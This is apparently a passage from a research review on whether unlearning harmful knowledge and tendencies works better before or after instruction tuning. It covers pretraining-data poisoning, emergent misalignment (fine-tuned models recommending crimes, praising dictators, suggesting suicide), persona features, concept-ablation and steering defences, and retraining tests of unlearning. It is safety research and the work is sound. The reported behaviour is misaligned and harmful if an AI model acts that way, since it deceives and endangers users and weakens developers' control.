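These experiments show that the poison's effect persists through post-training, since models without the poison don't behave this way. They give little reason to expect ordinary tendencies to be as hard to remove. An attacker designs the documents to have a lasting effect, and the planted behaviour may rarely appear in normal conversations, in which case post-training has few chances to correct it. Deceptive answers to everyday questions would appear more often, giving post-training more chances to correct them.

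Traces of unwanted text can also remain in the weights without affecting behaviour much. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examined the output layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which turns the model's last activations into a score for every possible token. In both the base and the instruction-tuned model, several of the main directions in this layer corresponded to groups of words too objectionable to print. The vocabulary therefore survived post-training, but the tuned model may almost never use it.

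There is a fairly good case for acting on planted behaviour before instruction tuning, because post-training has been shown not to remove it. But if poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining data is enough, filtering would have to catch nearly all of the poison. Unlearning needs a forget set, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted has no obvious way to build one.

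## What intervening during fine-tuning shows about the starting model

Other researchers have fine-tuned a single model on bad examples and interfered with its activations while it learned, to study how tuning uses what a model already holds, which comparing models with different pretraining doesn't show. If blocking an existing concept changes what the model learns, the training was probably relying on that concept. Most of this work studies emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond a narrow training task.

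### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose sample answers contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. Most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when they instead trained on the same code presented as material for a security course, so the code can't be the whole cause. One explanation is that the model treats bad answers as evidence about what sort of author wrote them, and a security teacher is a different sort of author from a saboteur. The effect was moderate even in GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers across a set of 48.

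In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this beyond code. They had GPT-4o write questions with wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of it, each on a single field. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

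Wang and colleagues found that misalignment also spread when they used reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples do. They take this as a hint that the model already had some representation of general misalignment before this training. In their written reasoning, some of the resulting models mentioned playing another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

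### The characters a model already knows

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the features of the post-trained model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

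The feature with the strongest effect, called the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them nasty. On this account, writing as a nasty character makes wrong answers more likely, so fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. All the models they fine-tuned had already been through post-training, so the experiments can't show how much of the structure came from the base model.

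Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for its origin in the pretraining text. They found similar features in four open-weight models, and adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. That makes an origin in pretraining more likely, but it doesn't show that a model would lack the features if it had never been trained on such stories. Even the filtered model from Tice's group showed emergent misalignment, though the filter had left many human villains in its data.

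Some of the evidence is less conclusive than it sounds because of how researchers use the term "base model". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested six models on 822 prompts from real conversations and reports that the "base model's representations" predict, before any harmful fine-tuning, how far the misalignment will spread to each prompt. "Base model" here means only the model as it was before that fine-tuning, and at least five of the six had already been instruction-tuned.

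A competing explanation is that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the effect may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on something new. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning on harmless data also causes a little misalignment, which is consistent with forgetting playing a part. But forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because OpenAI's researchers got about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been taught to refuse harmful requests. The two explanations may have similar implications for early erasure, since both could trace the misalignment to the base model. Forgetting could expose bad behaviour that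 post-training had suppressed, and harmful examples could bring out a villainous role that the base model already knew how to play.

However, the effect is less dependable than the early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. Larger models were more susceptible.

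### Blocking a concept while the model learns

PEARL, the method from He and colleagues, corrects a model that already misbehaves, while concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the misbehaviour. In CAFT, the developer finds directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. The developer leaves the training data unchanged, including the bad examples.

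For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the method replaces each activation h with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Then h′·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the later layers receive no component along v.

The projection also blocks the learning signal along v. Training works backwards from the loss, and if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to h as

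$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = g - (g\cdot v)\,v$$

With g = (1, 1), for example, g·v is 1.4 and the gradient becomes (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along v either. Moving h along v changes nothing after the projection, so the loss does not push h in that direction. The model may still learn to represent the concept along other directions or in layers that the developer did not modify.

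According to Nadaf, Casademunt's group reported that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment by an order of magnitude, but they needed a finished misaligned model to find the activation directions it targets. This makes it hard to tell whether the concept existed before the harmful training. Nadaf's version finds the directions before that training, in an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processes the same response twice, after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that describes the speaker as careful. Since the response is identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

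When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice, 27.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Blocking the persona directions throughout training reduced that rate to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the starting model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and nearly all of the answers were still coherent. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the starting model already had. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, and Nadaf leaves open whether pretraining created the structure or post-training sharpened it.

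The blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Its score for following the training examples fell from 0.902 to 0, so the projection may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method that prevents learning altogether would prevent misalignment just as well. The paper tests CAFT and other methods on data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one case, the examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Across nine such tests, CAFT did worse on average than the best alternatives, although the uncertainty was large.

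Eight of those nine tests started from tuned models. The other used the base version of Gemma-2-27B and examples that combined writing in capitals with sycophancy. In that test, CAFT did not suppress the sycophancy, and the researchers' own methods did so only partly. Those methods attach a small add-on that already has the unwanted trait during training, so that there is less pressure on the model to learn it, and then remove the add-on. One trait in one base model is thin evidence, but it does not support the idea that CAFT reveals something about base models in particular.

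### Why blocking a concept isn't erasing it

CAFT leaves the concept in the weights, so it becomes available again as soon as the developer stops the projection. An early erasure would have to change the weights, and Nadaf's attempts to do so went badly. One attempt removed the persona directions from the weight matrices that write to the activations. Afterward, it took no more steering than before to bring out misalignment. When Nadaf extracted the persona structure again, about 97% of it lay in the space the edit had cleared. All the edits used the same rough method of translating activations into weights, so a better method might work.

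The projection hides the persona directions from the rest of the model and also stops the weights from updating along them. Nadaf tested the second effect alone and found a misalignment rate of 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in ordinary training. Blocking these updates therefore seems to achieve very little if later layers can still use the concept. The comparison with the successful projection is rough, because Nadaf trained fewer of the model's matrices in this test.

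Training can also overcome weaker interventions that penalise the unwanted directions or features instead of removing them. Nadaf describes two such attempts by other groups. In one, the model came to represent the trait along different directions. In the other, the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Reinforcement learning might rebuild an erased tendency in the same way.

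### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering does the reverse of CAFT by adding the unwanted trait to the activations during training. It uses a persona vector, the direction in a model's activations that goes with a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in plain language. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt that asks for the trait and again under one that asks for the opposite. For N questions, the vector at layer l is the average difference:

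$$e^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{l}_{+}(q_i) - h^{l}_{-}(q_i)\right], \qquad \tilde h^{l} = h^{l} + \alpha\, e^{l}$$

Here h₊ and h₋ are the average activations over the two answers to question q, and α sets how strongly to steer. During fine-tuning, the model uses the steered activation on the right. Since the vector already makes the model more evil, which helps it predict bad answers, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training.

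Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four harmful datasets. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | General, no steering | General, with steering | Same subject, no steering | Same subject, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
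| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%. The result for code is the most informative because the model still wrote insecure code about as often as before but hardly misbehaved elsewhere. Learning to write insecure code must therefore be at least partly separable from becoming broadly misaligned. With the other three datasets, steering also reduced the bad behaviour the examples taught directly, so those results are harder to interpret. Each figure comes from a single run.

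Steering failed in reinforcement learning, the stage that Sondej's group worries about most. Ordinary GRPO raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the evil vector at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38.3%. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which the vector spoils. A simpler method, mixing in 5% ordinary safe examples, gave 91.3% accuracy. When Kaczér and colleagues chose the safe examples carefully, this method also worked against the four harmful datasets nearly as well as steering did.

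Steering can have side effects on refusals too. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), with different amounts of steering. The hallucination data damaged the models' refusals. Without steering, harmful requests from a standard test succeeded 61.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 72.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. With the strongest steering, those rates fell to 22.0%, 4.4% and 6.3%. The models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time, so the hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination.

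For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave different results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on that same test was 48% both before and after, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect on refusals. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. Still, if the direction for one trait is partly entangled with refusal, removing it from a base model could also change how readily an assistant later trained from that model learns to refuse, though none of these experiments tested this.

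### Leaving the harmful data out

CAFT keeps the harmful data in fine-tuning and blocks a concept the model could use when learning from it. It therefore can't show that a base model's bad behaviour persists when developers exclude harmful data from tuning. If the misalignment disappears when the concept is blocked, the harmful data must have been acting through that concept, but this doesn't show what the concept would have done without the data.

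As a control, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers in the same fields. Those copies stayed aligned, as did copies of the version without safety training, so a short round of fine-tuning on good data didn't bring out whatever villainous characters GPT-4o had learned to imitate. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, but misalignment became visible only when the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

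One result points the other way. The version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. So a bad tendency in the starting model can grow even when the new data is clean. But OpenAI's researchers think this tendency probably came from training the model to comply with every request, which happened during post-training. If so, unlearning applied to the base model would have come too early to remove it.

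Adding good data after harmful training does not have the same effect as leaving the harmful data out. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, training it on just 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment back to almost zero. Such a quick recovery looks more like the misalignment was suppressed than removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports this interpretation by describing models that seem aligned on ordinary questions after further training on harmless data, but misbehave again when a question contains cues from the original harmful training.

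Subliminal learning is a closer test of whether excluding harmful data is enough. A model with some trait generates training data for a second model, which acquires the trait even though the developer has filtered out anything that visibly expresses it. The two models need to share a starting point. Filtering text by its meaning can therefore miss some of what a model learns from it, because that depends on the weights of the model being trained. This doesn't show that bad tendencies survive from pretraining, though, because the trait comes from the model that generated the data. Erasing the trait from the shared base model might not prevent the transfer if the model that generates the data acquired the trait later.

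These experiments best support one argument for early erasure, that later training builds on what a model already has. Blocking a persona can change what a model learns from harmful fine-tuning, and supplying the persona from outside can keep the model from generalizing a narrow lesson. A developer who expects some bad examples or badly designed rewards in post-training therefore has a reason to care which characters the base model can play. But the interventions that worked continued throughout the harmful training, whereas an early erasure would have to last without further intervention. None of these experiments removed a persona from a base model's weights and then put that model through ordinary instruction tuning.

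Even a successful removal might weaken abilities a developer wants to keep. In another test, Nadaf kept harmful fine-tuning from changing the weights most closely associated with the persona. Misalignment fell modestly, but the model's score for writing convincingly as a bad character dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. A model needs some of that ability to create a believable murderer in a novel.

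## How to compare unlearning on base and tuned models fairly

None of the experiments described so far unlearns the same material from the same model both before and after instruction tuning. DUET comes closest, but its tuned copy was trained on the facts just before unlearning. Comparing results across separate studies doesn't solve the problem, because the studies differ in where the model learned the facts, how often and in what words the facts appeared in training, what text the unlearning used, how the researchers tested the result, and how thoroughly they searched for good settings. Any one of these differences can change the outcome.

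### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that handle images. They paired real faces and landmarks, which the models already knew, with invented counterparts, which they taught the models by fine-tuning. They then ran NPO on each kind with identical settings. Knowledge of the invented people and landmarks collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

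They also give a proof about the cost of forgetting. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to other knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. No such weights exist for pretrained knowledge. If unlearning has to lower the score on the target by γ, then under the proof's assumptions the score on other concepts must fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

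where K, μ and ε₀ are constants from those assumptions. Once the first term dominates, doubling the required forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum damage. The part about fine-tuned knowledge is close to trivial, and it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. It does suggest why newly taught facts make unlearning look easy. Of the eight earlier image benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list, only two, one of them *PULSE*, test knowledge from pretraining.

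### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The best evidence on this point for text comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They define removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose it dated from 1949. If unlearning has really removed the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

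$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it by retraining. They choose almost unrelated facts, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on 628 and measure its accuracy on the other 157. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so any held-out fact the model recovers must have been in the weights all along. Facts this independent are hard to find, and to get them they cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and computer security questions to 785.

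Their measure, the recovery rate, differs from the recovery fraction R:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Because the questions have four options, random guessing alone gives a rate well above zero. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pretrained facts when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Stronger unlearning helped little. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates of historical events.

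The fourth dataset, random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, had to be corrected. In the first version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays. A conference reviewer's question about duplicate names led to the discovery of the mistake. With unique names, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on random wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. Below 35% is about as low as the rate can go, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining.

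The test might have missed birthdays that were still in the model. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then ran unlearning only on the second half, which guaranteed that the facts stayed in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, at least those hidden in this way.

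After the correction, a reader asked Roger online whether the birthdays were easy to remove because they were made up or because the model had learned them in fine-tuning, and suggested testing this by scattering invented facts through a pretraining corpus. The discussion produced only a guess that both matter. Random birthdays are also isolated facts, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since the exact year of an event is fairly isolated too, and the years came back about as fully as the other pretrained facts.

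The answer affects how useful the existing benchmarks are. If the stage of training is what matters, fine-tuned facts can't stand in for hazardous biology learned in pretraining, however realistic they look. If the problem is that the facts are artificial, researchers could write more realistic ones.

### How often the model met a fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, put invented facts into pretraining, though they were studying the effect of how often a fact appears. They wrote 10,000 biographies and 60,000 questions about them, and repeated the biographies of a sixth of the people ten times as often as the rest. They trained four small GPT-2 models (20 to 210 million parameters) on all the biographies, but only on the questions about half of the people. The biographies stood in for pretraining text and the questions for instruction tuning, although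 the models trained on both at once. After training, the models scored around 80% on questions about the other half.

Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, such as people's employers, using only the questions. In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on those questions below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But the model could still complete the sentence about the employer in many of the biographies, with accuracy about 20 points higher for frequent people than for rare ones. Larger models also lost the ability to answer the questions, but could complete even more of the biographies. Training on the answer "I don't know" hardly affected biography completion, and accuracy stayed at 98% or above.

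Invented facts can resist unlearning when a model learns them in pretraining. This is only weak evidence about whether to unlearn before or after instruction tuning, because the experiment had no matching group of facts added by fine-tuning and no retraining test.

For real facts, the researchers used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that text, and then unlearned either 100 common pairs or 100 rare ones. The common pairs were at least 100 times as frequent. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare pairs more thoroughly. In some runs it stopped answering questions about the common pairs but kept at least 99% of its original performance at judging whether a given answer was true.

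The OLMo model that Krishnan and colleagues used had already undergone supervised tuning on Tulu, an instruction dataset, although they call it "pre-trained". That label could lead readers to mistake the result for evidence about base models.

### How the training text worded it

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts fixed and varied the wording. One of their datasets has 862 facts about 100 fictional people, and the other extends TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned several models of two to eight billion parameters on either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. To unlearn, they used gradient ascent or a task vector, which overfits a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights:

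$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

where α sets the strength. They ran each method at many strengths, plotted the retain score against the forget score, and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the model loses wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate, and a larger area is better.

The models had different scores before unlearning. On unseen wording, Llama-2 7B gave the right completion an average probability of 0.47 after training on one description and 0.68 after training on three. Wu and colleagues therefore divided each score by its starting value before measuring the area. By this measure, unlearning worked better after training on paraphrases.

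Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, show that the effect of paraphrases on unlearning depends on which facts have them. Unlearning became harder when only the facts to be forgotten had three wordings, and easier when only the retained facts did. When all facts had three wordings, unlearning was easier overall. These comparisons don't separate wording from frequency, because a fact with three wordings also appears in three texts. The first result agrees with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn.

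Unlearning worked worst on paragraphs that combine several facts. When a biography held both a fact to forget and facts to keep, the area was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, so unlearning couldn't separate them. Training samples with one fact each generally gave 0.6 or more. Unlearning whole paragraphs worked better than unlearning single facts from them. Results also improved when the training paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned facts and leave pretraining to future work. But a base model's knowledge probably resembles the mixed paragraphs, because web pages also mix facts.

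Instruction tuning can change these conditions before unlearning begins. If the tuning data repeat many of the facts a developer wants to keep, unlearning after tuning may do less damage for that reason alone. It may also become harder if the data repeat the unwanted facts.

### Documents, questions and the form of the test

A developer would naturally unlearn from documents in a base model and from questions and answers in an assistant, but this choice affects the results. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference worked best when the unlearning, the retraining and the test all used multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the answers. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget text was on the right subject but didn't necessarily contain the tested facts. An experimenter who gave the base model documents and the assistant questions could easily mistake an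 effect of the data for an effect of when the unlearning was done.

The form of the test can matter even more. Question answering suits an assistant, while text completion suits a base model, and Krishnan and colleagues found that the two tests often disagreed about whether a model had forgotten anything. In a starker case from Chew and colleagues, RMU lowered one model's accuracy at recognising things in pictures from 74.9% to 4.5%, but its accuracy on text questions about the same things fell only from 79.9% to 74.1%.

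They also warn against testing on the examples used for unlearning. When tested on new pictures of the same subjects, models had often forgotten less of the unwanted material, and kept less of the rest, than the original examples suggested. For text, the equivalent precaution is to test with new wordings.

### Equal settings and equal effort

The same training settings can work well for one unlearning method and badly for another. When Chew and colleagues compared two methods at a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. KL Min seemed useless at that rate, but at 0.00005 it won by a wide margin. Giving every method the same amount of training therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison, though many studies treat it as enough. *GRACE* (2026), for instance, runs each method for 200 steps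 with eight examples per step.

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings chosen for one model or dataset frequently fail on another, and that finding good ones can take up to seven rounds of tuning. The same may be true of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If researchers develop a method on Zephyr and then try it unchanged on a base model, a poor result may only mean that the settings were not adjusted for the base model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) takes a better approach, giving all methods the same training budget but choosing the learning rate and other settings separately for each. It also notes that the rule for picking which saved version of the model to report can change how the methods rank. A comparison of unlearning before and after instruction tuning should therefore give each order the same number of trials to find good settings and use the same rule for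 picking the saved version.

### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would start from one base model that learned the material in pretraining and change only when the unlearning happens. Yu and colleagues came close when they reordered the training stages and found that the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20% between orders. But they changed when the model learned the material, and always unlearned last.

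The main difficulty is finding a control model that never saw the material. Yoon and colleagues note that harmless training should ideally not produce the forgotten answers in such a model. For real hazardous knowledge, the control could be a filtered model like those from O'Brien's group, though their filter was imprecise. A cleaner option is to pretrain two small models on the same corpus and add invented facts to one of them. Experimenters could then set how often each fact appears and in how many wordings, and mix it into paragraphs with other facts. Fine-tuning a third model on the same facts would answer the reader's question to Roger.

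From these base models they would make four assistants, using the same instruction data in the same order:

| Assistant | Saw the material? | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Control that never saw it | No | Tune |
| Control without unlearning | Yes | Tune |
| Early erasure | Yes | Unlearn, then tune |
| Late erasure | Yes | Tune, then unlearn |

The instruction data should leave out the material to be forgotten, or tuning would teach it again. Unlearning should use the same forget set before and after tuning, with the material written as both documents and questions. The control without unlearning shows how much of the knowledge survives ordinary tuning, since a model can lose some facts during tuning even without unlearning.

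The strength of each erasure should also be set so that the finished assistants have equal general ability, because almost any method can look thorough if it runs until the model breaks. That ability should be measured after both unlearning and instruction tuning, since tuning may repair some of the damage from an early erasure. MMLU alone isn't enough to measure it. Krishnan and colleagues found that scores on a short version hardly changed even when unlearning had made the model considerably worse at answering questions in its own words. Repeating the comparison at several levels of damage, as Wu and colleagues did, would show whether the same order does better at every level.

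At this point late erasure still has an advantage, because the model has had no training since. The experimenters should therefore give all four assistants the same further training on harmless data, and test them before and after. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that later fine-tuning tends to reverse earlier alignment, and their theory predicts a stronger reversal when the earlier training data were less varied. If late erasure of a tendency behaves similarly, testing straight afterwards will overstate how well the erasure lasts.

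The comparison could end with Deeb and Roger's retraining test, run on copies of the four assistants. If an order of unlearning and instruction tuning does well in ordinary use but fails this test, it has suppressed the material without removing it.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They give the percentage of questions about the forgotten material that each assistant answers correctly. Lower scores are better, down to the score of the control that never saw the material.

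| Assistant | When first finished | After one more equal round |
|---|---|---|
| Control that never saw it | 33 | 33 |
| Control without unlearning | 63 | 63 |
| Early erasure | 50 | 52 |
| Late erasure | 36 | 49 |

In the first column, late erasure scores 36 and early erasure scores 50 (lower is better). Late erasure looks almost perfect, only three points above a model that never had the knowledge. After another round of training, the scores are 49 and 52, so its lead falls from 14 points to 3. The lead shrinks because only the early-erased model had been trained after erasure when the first scores were taken. Late erasure's 13-point rise is plausible, since Klochkov's unlearned model gained 18 points from one round of instruction tuning.

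We can use the controls to convert the scores into shares of the original knowledge. The control that learned the material scores 63 and the one that never saw it scores 33, so the knowledge accounts for 30 points. When first finished, the early-erased assistant shows 17 of those points (57%) and the late-erased one shows 3 (10%). After the further round, they show 63% and 53%. The control that never saw the material stays at 33, so the increase can't come from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

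Even the second column slightly favours late erasure, because late erasure has been through only one round of later training and early erasure has been through two. After one round each, late erasure scores 49 and early erasure 50, which is practically a tie. A company that keeps its weights private and never trains the model again can reasonably use the first column. The second column is more realistic for a model with public weights.

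A difference of three points is also hard to measure. Deeb and Roger report an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points in their accuracies, using 157 held-out questions in each of two runs. With scores near 50%, detecting a three-point difference between two assistants would take about 2,100 independent questions for each. It would also take repeated training runs, because two runs with the same settings can differ.
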